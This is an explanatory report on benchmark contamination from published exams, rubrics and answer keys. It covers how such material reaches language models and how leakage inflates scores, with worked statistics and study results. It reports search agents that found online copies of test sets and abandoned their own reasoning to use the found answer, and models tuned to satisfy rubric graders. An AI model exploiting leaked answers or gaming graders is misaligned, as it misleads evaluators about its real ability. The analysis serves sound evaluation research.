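# Benchmark contamination when grading rubrics, model answers and exam materials are public

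## Exams as tests of language models, and what is published about them

Researchers and AI companies often test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with exams written for people, including school-leaving papers, university finals and bar exams. These exams offer ready-made questions, an established standard and human results for comparison. However, exam boards, professional bodies and universities publish old questions together with their marking schemes and model answers, and developers who train models on text from the web will probably include some of this material. A model trained on the expected answer may then score well without having the skill that the question tests. This problem is usually called benchmark contamination. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items used to compare models.

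### Candidate and grader

A language model can answer exam questions or mark the answers. A candidate model answers the questions and is scored on accuracy, meaning the share it gets right, or on the marks it earns where the answers are in prose. A grading model, also called an LLM judge, marks answers written by people or other models. Essays have no list of correct marks to check a grader against, so researchers report how well its marks agree with those of human examiners. Williamson (2026) makes the same distinction for human markers in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the regulator of school qualifications in England. "Accuracy" suits questions with one correct mark, while "agreement", usually with a senior examiner, is the better word where marking takes judgement and several marks may be legitimate.

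Many tests use language models as both candidate and grader. In LEXam, a benchmark made from Swiss law exams, a candidate model writes an answer and a grading model compares it with the professor's reference answer. The candidate's published score therefore depends on both models, and either may have been trained on the professor's answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading written legal answers, reports that legal AI benchmarks and teaching tools have converged since 2025 on a similar design, in which an expert writes criteria for each task and a model checks answers against them.

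Grading models also mark students' work. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that marks practice answers for the New South Wales school-leaving exam, on a study platform with more than 5,700 registered students. In England, Ofqual's rules do not allow exam boards to let a model alone decide a student's mark, though Williamson sees promise in using models to check human marking.

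### The layers of exam material

"The answers" to an exam can mean several kinds of document, some of which reveal much more than others.

| Layer | What it holds | Usual publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The task as candidates saw it | Exam boards, bar examiners, universities |
| Marking scheme (rubric) | The criteria for one question and the points each earns | Exam boards, authors of benchmarks |
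| Gold answer | An official or expert-written answer to the question | Professors, bar examiners, authors of benchmarks |
| Graded scripts | Real candidates' answers with their marks or examiners' comments | Exam boards, bar examiners |
| General grading regulation | Rules for every question in an exam, such as the scale and the meaning of each grade | Governments, exam authorities |
| Doctrinal material | The statutes, cases, textbooks and commentary that state the subject | Legislatures, courts, academic publishers |

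The marking scheme and the gold answer together form the answer key.

AQA, one of the boards that set school exams in England, releases its exam materials on a fixed schedule, first to schools and then to the public. According to AQA's *Assessment materials* page, schools could download the summer 2026 question papers ten days after each exam and the mark schemes on results day in August. The public gets both on 9 July 2027, along with the examiners' reports, and most of the material then stays on the website for three years. Pearson, a rival publisher, locks its newest papers for 12 months so that schools can set them as mock exams, according to its *Students, Parents & Carers* page.

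Fairness is the main reason to publish exam materials. Williamson describes a tradition of releasing past papers to show students what an exam will assess and how, and adds that a qualification, like a currency, keeps its value only while the public trusts it. In the United States, the College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams for high-school students, publishes more than past papers. Its *Free-Response Questions (FRQs) and Scoring Information* offers three years of questions and scoring guidelines, plus sample responses from real exam takers with commentary.

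Bar examiners, who license lawyers, publish for much the same reason. The California Bar Examination's *Essay Questions and Selected Answers* for February 2023 contains five essay questions, each with two answers by applicants who passed with high grades. A notice at the front warns that these are not "model" answers and may contain mistakes, so they count as graded scripts rather than gold answers. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), whose essay questions appear in many states' exams, sells something closer to an answer key. Its *MEE Practice Questions Bundle* contains 118 past questions, each with an analysis of the issues that a top-scoring answer might discuss. A library guide at Suffolk University lists free older questions and analyses, and point sheets for the bar exam's practical tasks.

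Publishing exam materials does little damage when the candidates are human. Williamson notes that English boards write new papers for each session and do not generally reuse questions, so a student who memorises last year's marking scheme learns what the exam is like but not the answers to the new questions. A benchmark built from old papers lacks that protection, because the model is tested on questions whose marking schemes have already been published.

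Researchers also publish questions with rubrics and gold answers. This lets other groups repeat a measurement and find its errors, and saves them the work of writing good answer keys again. For PLawBench, a Chinese benchmark of legal practice tasks, Nagl estimates that each item, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time.

A general grading regulation contains no answers to particular questions. A German ordinance of 1981 sets a scale of 0 to 18 points for the state law exams and divides it into seven named grades. Thai bar examiners use a similar eight-tier scheme. In New South Wales, the exam authority publishes a glossary of the verbs used in questions, and Xu and colleagues give it to their grading model together with the syllabus and the descriptions of each performance band. According to the glossary, an answer to an "explain" question must link causes with effects,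 but the glossary does not supply the causes for any given question.

### What counts as contamination

Contamination occurs when a model sees test material, in training or by searching during the test, and its score therefore overstates the ability the test is meant to measure. Studying the statutes, cases and textbooks that any candidate should know is not contamination, because it improves the ability as well as the score.

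Whether exposure to exam materials counts as contamination depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure only whether a model can apply a marking scheme, including the scheme in the prompt is not contamination, since human examiners also mark with the scheme beside them. If it is meant to measure whether the model can judge answers without a scheme, earlier exposure to that scheme in training spoils the result. Past papers are harder to classify. Examiners want human candidates to practise on them, but if a benchmark is made of those same papers, a model trained on them has already seen the test questions.

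### Three measures of agreement

Claims about grading models rest mostly on three statistics.

Rank correlation depends only on the order in which two graders place the scripts. It is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are the common versions.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) also accounts for the size of the gaps between marks. It is 1 minus the ratio of two averages. The first is the average squared difference between the two graders' marks over all scripts. The second is what that average would be if the second grader's marks were assigned to the scripts at random. QWK is 1 when the graders' marks are identical, 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. Because the differences are squared, one gap of four points counts as much as sixteen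 gaps of one point.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters and does not require every rater to have marked every script. On a numerical scale, disagreement is again the squared difference. Expected disagreement is calculated from all the marks pooled together, regardless of who gave them, so a consistently harsh or generous grader lowers alpha sharply.

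In a made-up example of how far these can differ, an examiner and two grading models mark five scripts on the German scale, where 4 points is a pass.

| | Examiner | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script A | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Script B | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Script C | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Script D | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Script E | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Average mark | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Rank correlation with examiner | | −1 | 1 |
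| QWK with examiner | | −1 | 0.31 |
| Alpha with examiner | | −0.80 | 0.05 |

Model X's average mark matches the examiner's, but it ranks the scripts in reverse order. Its marks differ from the examiner's by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points, so the average squared difference is 8. Assigning the same marks at random would give an expected value of 4, so QWK is 1 − 8/4 = −1. Model X passes the two scripts that the examiner failed and fails the two best, which a comparison of averages alone would not show. Model Y ranks the scripts correctly but marks each one three points too high. That does no harm if the purpose is to rank candidates, but all five now pass. Nagl makes the same objection to treating correlation as accuracy, and several frameworks that Williamson reviews recommend also checking the spread of marks and the largest discrepancies.

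### How far human examiners agree

The human marks in such a comparison are uncertain, and in law very uncertain. In Hufeld's *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (2024, roughly "every marking a different grade"), 23 markers graded 15 scripts from one practice exam in administrative law at the University of Munich. Each marker graded ten scripts, so every script received 15 or 16 independent marks. The markers had a suggested solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. One script received marks ranging from 4 to 14 points, and another received 2 from one marker and 11 from another. Four scripts had a failing average, but 27 of their 61 marks were passes.

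Bavaria's exam rules require a third marker when the first two differ by three points or more, so Hufeld treats one point either side of the average as tolerable error. On a normal curve fitted to the results, only 42% of marks would fall within that range. The markers were volunteers, some perhaps new to the work, and they were marking a beginners' exercise, so marking in the state exams, which includes a second marker, may well be more consistent. It would still have to be much more consistent for a single mark to be reliable.

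Agreement between markers is also limited on other law exams. Nagl's review cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's marks was 0.58, on a scale where 1 means that the marks reflect only differences between the scripts. Three reviewers of German case solutions for BenGER, a benchmark by Nagl and colleagues, reached 0.63. Experts agreed at a QWK of 0.49 for LEXam and at an alpha of 0.74 for GreekBarBench, which is built on the Greek bar exam. These figures are not directly comparable because the statistics and tasks differ. Markers agree more closely when they have a detailed grading scheme. In a German mock exam in public law, the typical spread between markers was 5.25 points in a group without a scheme and 2.94 in a group with one.

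Even a perfect grading model would therefore not be expected to correlate perfectly with human examiners. In test theory, if examiners' errors are independent, an error-free grader's correlation with a set of marks equals the square root of those marks' reliability. This gives a rough ceiling of √0.58, or about 0.76, against one of the 17 professors, and 0.98 against the average of all 17, which had a reliability of 0.96. A correlation of 0.76 might therefore be the best that honest grading could achieve against one professor's marks, but might be mediocre against the average.

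BenGER's grading model scored 0.76 for agreement with the mean of its three reviewers. This is not directly comparable with the reviewers' 0.63 agreement with each other, because the mean of three people's grades is steadier than one person's. The ceiling for the model's score is near 0.91. Nagl finds the same mismatch in most of the legal studies that report both figures, which compare the model with a mean or a majority and the humans with each other.

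To get above the ceiling, a grader has to share the examiner's errors as well as standards. It might have learned from that examiner's earlier marks, or from the same written solution, and so have the same blind spots. The statistics cannot distinguish these cases from good judgement. Morley and Walland (2025), in *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking*, point out that two markers may give the same mark for different reasons, and they trust an examiner's account of those reasons far more than a model's. Williamson draws on older work on automated essay scoring for a stricter rule. A developer whose only evidence is agreement may claim that the model predicts human marks, but not that it marks as humans do, because any method that yields the right numbers, including recalling the answer key, would pass the same test.

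## How published exam material reaches a model

An answer key, or something close to it, can reach a model in four ways. Developers may collect it along with the rest of the web for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. They may include it in the question-and-answer sets they use in later training. They may use a marking scheme to reward the model's practice answers, or show the scheme to a second copy of the model that acts as a teacher. Finally, a model with web access can look up the answer during the test. These routes leave different traces, so a check designed for one can miss the others.

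### Web pages in pretraining

Pretraining adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next word in a vast amount of text. If a page in that text prints a question followed by the official answer, the model becomes more likely to produce that answer after that question. It can learn some passages well enough to reproduce them word for word, even though it doesn't store the pages themselves. With other passages, it may retain only a tendency towards the right answer, which is much harder to detect.

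Collections of web text contain a good deal of test material. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched three large collections for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted it as present if at least 80% of the strings turned up. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection drawn from about ten years of web crawls, they found 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Of the benchmark questions they found in that collection, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, compared with 58% of those they found in an unfiltered crawl from January 2025.

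Some benchmark questions were online before they became part of a benchmark. One web crawl contained three of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Other questions had spread from benchmarks into online quizzes, or into blogs and papers that quoted them as examples.

Finding a question in a public crawl does not prove that a particular model trained on it, because developers filter their data and rarely publish it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looks for evidence in the models instead. It covers 20 benchmarks and four public base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained as chatbots.

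The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation, but switched off the signals that normally end its output. A base model then answers the question and goes on to write more questions and answers in the same format. They compared this extra text with the rest of the test set. They counted an item as leaked only if it was absent from the input and the model wrote out the full question, all the options or accompanying text, and the official answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

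They then recomputed each model's ordinary test score with every leaked item marked wrong. The table shows the leaked share for five of the 20 benchmarks and the average scores across all 20.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
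| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash drops from first place to last. In the study's examples, it wrote out test items in their original order and reproduced the typo "examble" from one HumanEval task. Scattered web pages are unlikely to preserve that order, so the model had probably trained on copies of the dataset itself. It also wrote out worked solutions from GSM8K, the closest thing in the study to an examiner's model answers.

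The recomputed score is harsh by design, because it gives no credit for leaked items that the model could have solved anyway. It is fairer to compare accuracy on the leaked items with accuracy on the rest. On GPQA, the study's figures imply that ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked items correctly and 50% of the others, while the other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. On GSM8K the gap is much smaller, about 92% against 86%. These comparisons are rough, since leaked items may be easier than the rest, and a model may have trained on an item without writing it out in this test.

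The method can also produce false alarms. WinoGrande, one of the 20 benchmarks, consists of paired sentences that differ in a single word, so a model that sees one can construct the other. The method flagged 13% to 14% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models. The researchers do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage, but they still count against the averages and account for about a third of the small drops for DeepSeek and Hy3.

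### Question-and-answer sets in later training

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on questions paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Past exam papers with model answers already have this form. Fine-tuning pushes the model directly towards the given answer, so the material has a more concentrated effect than a web page does. The model can learn the answer's content as well as its style and layout. Some developers now also put such examples into pretraining. *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open pretraining dataset, includes instruction and reasoning data.

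The continuation test works less well on chatbots, which normally stop once they have answered. Researchers can also look for details that the model could not have taken from the task. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computing tasks, checks each result with hidden tests that work much like a confidential marking scheme. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was asked to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check.

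The researchers used another model to look for such rules across the benchmark. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 and 6 of 66.

Some of these may be good guesses. Harmony textbooks give standard vocal ranges, so the chorale example is weaker evidence than it seems. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found better evidence in an earlier audit, which the study repeats in part. They edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept applying the old rule. Neither experiment shows which training data contained the rules.

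A developer can also train a model on new questions modelled closely on a test, which leaves no copied item for the model to recite. A lower score on altered tasks may then be the only sign of this training. On 89 coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or the starting code changed, although the altered tasks may also have been harder.

### Training with rubrics

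Researchers now publish rubrics in large numbers. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) released 1,100 legal and financial tasks with 19,356 expert-written criteria, and kept back a private set of tasks to help detect contamination in future models. Developers can use rubrics like these for training.

One way published exam material reaches a model is through training that uses the rubric to calculate a reward. The model writes several answers to a question, and a grading model checks each against the criteria and adds up the points. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many questions, the model learns what earns points without ever being shown the rubric.

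The other way to train on a rubric is to show it to a teacher model. Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, use two copies of one model. The student copy sees only the question and writes an answer, while the teacher copy also sees the rubric. At each word of the student's answer, both copies assign a probability to every possible next word, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The student gradually learns to write as if it could see the rubric. In one example, a patient with mild ear pain mentions ear drops from the pharmacy. The rubric rewards explaining possible causes and penalises recommending the drops without first finding out more about them.

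Bablani and colleagues tested both methods on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. They used 2,000 conversations for training, 500 for choosing the best version of each model and 2,500 for the final test. Teacher training ran for 200 steps of 32 conversations, so each conversation was used about three times. For the reward method, the model wrote eight answers per question and GPT-4.1 graded them. GPT-4.1 also graded the final test. The table shows scores on the 2,500 test conversations, where 1 is the maximum, with the best of four variants shown for the two teacher methods.

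| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.169 | 0.269 | 0.141 |
| Rubric as reward | 0.193 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| Rubric shown to the teacher | 0.215 | 0.347 | 0.213 |
| Gold answer shown to the teacher | 0.172 | 0.274 | 0.134 |
| Fine-tuning on gold answers | 0.136 | 0.251 | 0.189 |

Showing the rubric to the teacher raised all three models' scores by more than the sampling error (at most 0.008), though the researchers trained each version only once. Gold answers helped much less, and fine-tuning on them lowered the scores of both Qwen models. Bablani and colleagues explain that a gold answer is only one of many good answers. A student's draft usually takes a different approach, so the gold answer gives the teacher little help in correcting it, while a rubric applies to any draft. On the students' drafts, the teacher with the rubric differed from the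 student 1.7 times as much as the teacher with the gold answer did.

None of the test rubrics was in the training set, so the gains do not come from recalling the key to a test question. The models may have become better at giving health advice or at satisfying HealthBench's graders, for instance by asking for missing details, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly moved, so the training seems to have changed how the models answer more than what they know. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on a separate benchmark, ResearchQA, from 0.574 to 0.666 after training on 1,000 science questions from one rubric collection. Both benchmarks reward answers that cover a list of expected points, so a model could learn that habit from either.

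This kind of exposure is hard to detect afterwards. The model may never repeat a phrase from the rubrics, and the continuation test would then find nothing.

### When rubrics share a template

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training method for medical chatbots, shows how hard it is to say whether a published rubric has leaked. The researchers started from about 4,000 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics. For each of some 2,000 other medical dialogues, they retrieved similar HealthBench cases and criteria and gave these as examples to a model that wrote a new rubric. They then used the new rubrics as rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its score on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations kept out of the examples, rose from 7.0 to 27.5 out of 100, compared with 13.2 for GPT-4.1, a commercial model.

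The model's mark for completeness rose from 0.8 to 38.1 and its mark for accuracy from 24.1 to 31.8, but its mark for communication quality fell from 57.5 to 45.3. This suggests that the model learned to cover more of the points that rubrics list, but that its answers became somewhat harder to read.

Using the published rubrics as examples also raised the score. In a smaller comparison with another grader, the untrained model scored 7.2. After training, it scored 10.7 when the new rubrics were written without HealthBench examples and 17.9 when they were written with them. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the extra gain to rubrics that fit each case better, but the examples may also have passed on HealthBench's own conventions.

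To check for leakage, they compared the HealthBench material they had used with the 1,000 test conversations. For each item, they found the most similar test conversation and, separately, the most similar test rubric by comparing short sequences of characters. Near-identical conversations were rare, but very similar rubrics were common. Only a few items had a similarity of at least 0.90 for the conversation and at least 0.80 for the rubric, where 1 is identical. Rubrics also resembled others within the same set, which suggests widespread reuse of templates.

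The low count depends on how leakage is defined. One HealthBench criterion gives ten points for advising a new mother to contact emergency services if she has thoughts of harming herself or others. A training rubric for a different patient might contain almost the same criterion. A model trained on that rubric would learn what earns the ten points without seeing the test question. The combined check does not count this as leakage because the conversations differ. Wang, Liu and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as "generalization to unseen prompts within a common rubric framework". Exam marking schemes raise the same problem if they award marks for the same steps every year.

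### Search during the test

A model that searches the web can find the answer key without having trained on it. The key is then in the model's context only for that question. Others can check the search log for evidence of this if the developer makes the log available.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined the logs of three search agents from the company Perplexity. They ran the agents on three benchmarks in May and June 2025 and recorded every visit to a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents reached a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The figure was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA. In some logs, an agent dropped its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

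On Humanity's Last Exam, the Sonar Pro agent was over 10 percentage points more accurate on these questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. The questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran them. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed that Sonar Deep Research had benefited on GPQA, although the first comparison had shown no benefit. Because so few questions were affected, the loss is roughly half a point on the full Humanity's Last Exam, which matters only when leading models are very close.

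Blocking one site does not remove every copy. When Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages older than the benchmark, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell below those with unrestricted search, so newer pages had been helping, though some may have been legitimate sources. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were released with the usual protections, restricted access and canary strings (unique markers that let developers find and exclude test data), but other users uploaded open copies anyway, some with the markers removed.

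Exam questions are more exposed, because revision sites and question banks copy them widely. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical benchmarks. They used a grading model to check whether the retrieved text contained the answer as well as the question. It did for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark. On those questions, the agent's provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it found the answer and 79% just after. That overstates the benefit, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had no answer yet. They estimated that contamination inflated overall scores by up to 4%.

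Finding the answers online does not always raise a model's score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research was tested on 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, and opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. The high score without search may reflect medical knowledge or exposure to the same pages in training, and the search log does not show which.

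### What text-overlap filters catch

Developers who want to keep test material out of training data usually search the data for strings of words that also appear in the test. The filter for *MixtureVitae* is typical. It converts the benchmark text to lower case, drops common words such as "the", and lists every run of 13 remaining words, leaving out standard exam instructions. It then searches the training data for the same runs. A marking scheme copied from an exam board's website would match in many places, but only if the benchmark text included the scheme itself.

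Contamination filters often don't cover the answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues searched mainly for questions, because a short answer such as a number or an option letter appears in many unrelated texts. Exam boards such as AQA publish mark schemes separately from question papers, so a filter that lists only the questions can miss the complete answer key.

The method misses paraphrases even when the key is on the list. Suppose a marking scheme awards two marks "for stating that the offer lapsed when the buyer made a counter-offer at a lower price". A revision guide might explain that "by proposing a lower price, the buyer killed the original offer, so there was nothing left to accept". A student who read the guide would earn both marks, but the longest run of words the two passages share is "a lower price".

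*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, searches by meaning, using a web search engine to find pages that resemble a question and a language model to judge them. It identified questions that were online much more accurately than searching large training collections for exact wording did. However, searching for an answer key this way would also flag the textbook page that states the rule on counter-offers, which any candidate should have read.

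## How far exposure raises a candidate model's score

Researchers who control a model's training data can measure the effect of exposure directly. They train two models the same way, except that they add the test to one model's training data, and then compare the scores. Researchers outside the company can't do this with a finished commercial model, so they compare its scores on questions that were probably in its training data with its scores on questions that probably weren't. The controlled experiments are easier to interpret, but they use much smaller models.

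### Planting copies of a test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, provide the cleanest evidence on written answers. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test has 5,000 competition mathematics problems, each with a worked solution and a final answer that software can check. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights), on educational web pages mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test, solutions included. They trained each model on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so each added copy replaced ordinary text rather than lengthening the training.

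With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training text. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 20% of the smallest model's training text and only 2% of the largest's.

The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording but the same numbers and one with the same wording but new numbers. Scores on both fell to almost zero, however many copies the model had read, so the whole gain came from recalling particular solutions. The best reported result was 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, from models that had read no copies.

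A single copy of the benchmark in the training data didn't raise the score, but it did raise the probability that models gave to the official solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this probability token by token. From the trend across model sizes, they estimated the best that a model trained on clean text could do on this measure with unlimited computing power. Almost every model trained with just one copy did better. The estimated limit is an extrapolation from five small models and may be wrong, but a check based on probabilities could evidently detect exposure too slight to affect the score.

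### Written solutions and multiple-choice answers

Much less exposure is enough to raise multiple-choice scores. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training text of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. They repeated some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and kept 10,000 questions out for comparison. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

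| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 350 million | 774 million | 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 44.7 | 49.2 | 52.1 |
| 4 | 48.1 | 55.7 | 64.8 | 67.6 |
| 12 | 56.9 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 89.2 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
| 144 | 96.5 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the 350-million-parameter model's score by 11 points, while ten copies of MATH did almost nothing for a model of nearly the same size. MATH is a harder test, but the form of the answer also matters. A model can choose the right option by giving it slightly more probability than the others, but to write out a solution from memory, it has to recall dozens or hundreds of tokens in sequence. A model that recalled each token with 99% probability would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time.

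In practice, recall usually gets easier as a solution goes on, because the text so far helps to identify it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula. The model's surprise at token *t*, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, is roughly *E* + *A*·*t*^(−α). *E* is the part that never goes away, *A* sets the size of the rest, and α sets how fast the rest fades. Adding up the surprise over all the tokens gives the chance of reproducing the whole solution:

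- If *E* is above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length.
- If *E* is close to zero and α is 1 or less, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero.
- If *E* is close to zero and α is above 1, the total surprise stays finite, and the chance levels off at about e^(−*A*/(α−1)) however long the solution is.

Only heavily contaminated models reached the stage where length stopped mattering.

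The gain also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. The jump at 100 copies occurred at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature to 1 cut the scores of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. With the same change, the largest model trained on 316 copies lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

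Scores on essay exams may not jump so suddenly. On MATH, only the final answer earns credit, whereas an essay examiner awards points for each correct step, however it is worded. A model that remembered half of a marking scheme could earn perhaps half the marks.

### What later training does to the gain

Adding fresh text to the training data weakens the effect of contamination. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on up to 16 times as much text without adding copies of the benchmark, the uncontaminated models became better at predicting MATH solutions and the heavily contaminated ones became worse. The extra text made the smallest model worse only when the training data contained more than about 32 copies, but one copy was enough for the 93-million-parameter model.

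Bordt and colleagues found similar forgetting in a larger model. They took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After they continued ordinary training for 13% of the remaining steps, 87% of the gain disappeared. On two benchmarks the model was no longer significantly better than the uncontaminated version, and on the other two it kept a gain of about 2 points.

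In the smaller models, the gain disappeared completely only if the later training text was new. Part of it survived when a model kept training on the same 100 million tokens. Copies spread evenly through training also had more effect than copies bunched at the beginning or end. Past papers that appear on many revision sites would probably be spread evenly.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the gain from exposure. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate set of training problems. This made models that had already been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test better at predicting its solutions, but made those trained on more copies worse. On problems with changed numbers, however, fine-tuning improved prediction in 14 of 17 cases. The models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the solutions they had memorised, so a score that drops after fine-tuning may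 have been inflated beforehand.

Putting the test itself into the fine-tuning data can raise a model's score, and little fresh text may follow to dilute the effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already solve many of the problems. After fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, the model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. After fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests, it averaged 53.3%. The score rose by 18 points on AIME 2025 but stayed at 77.5% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples produced an average of 61.2%, higher than either.

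### How far the small models are a guide

The figure of 100 copies doesn't carry over to commercial models. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. A hundred copies of MATH would be about 0.001% of that, compared with 2% of the training data for the largest model in the MATH experiment. However, larger models can learn from fewer repetitions. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorisation, includes versions trained on 100 billion tokens with test questions planted among them. One copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. The models improved little, if at all, on questions from the same benchmarks that weren't in their training data. When the test format differed from that of the planted copies, more copies sometimes lowered accuracy.

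Commercial-scale models can memorise long solutions too, as ERNIE-5.5-Flash's recitation of GSM8K in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* shows.

The collapse on reworded problems is less likely to carry over to capable models. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could do almost no mathematics, so partly remembering a method did not help them. A capable model might remember the key step and work out the rest, even when the wording or the numbers change. A reworded test would then miss part of the effect of exposure.

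### Rewording questions for finished models

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six finished models on reworded questions. They took 100 questions from six MMLU subjects and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two new versions of each: a plain paraphrase and an "indirect reference", which described the key names and terms without stating them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Between the original and indirect versions, accuracy fell by 19.8 points in law (from 63.5% to 43.7%) and by the same amount in ethics, but by only 2.1 points in history.

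The law result rests on very few questions. The published percentages fit 16 questions answered by six models, with 61 correct answers out of 96 before the change and 42 after it. If GPT-4o had garbled three questions so badly that all six models went from right to wrong, 18 of the 19 lost answers would be explained. The researchers don't describe having a lawyer check that the new versions still had the same correct answers.

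Indirect wording can also make a question harder. Suppose the original names the parol evidence rule, and the new version describes it as the rule that keeps earlier oral promises out of a written contract. The candidate now has to identify the rule before applying it, so even a model that had never seen the original might lose marks.

The paraphrases are a fairer test because they keep the terms, but the results vary widely. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6 points, while GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, gained 8.9. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, where guessing would give 25%. That is so low for a strong reasoning model that its answers were probably misread. The paper's breakdown by subject also gives an average of 66.0% for the original questions, not 61.5%, which makes the average drop for indirect wording 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

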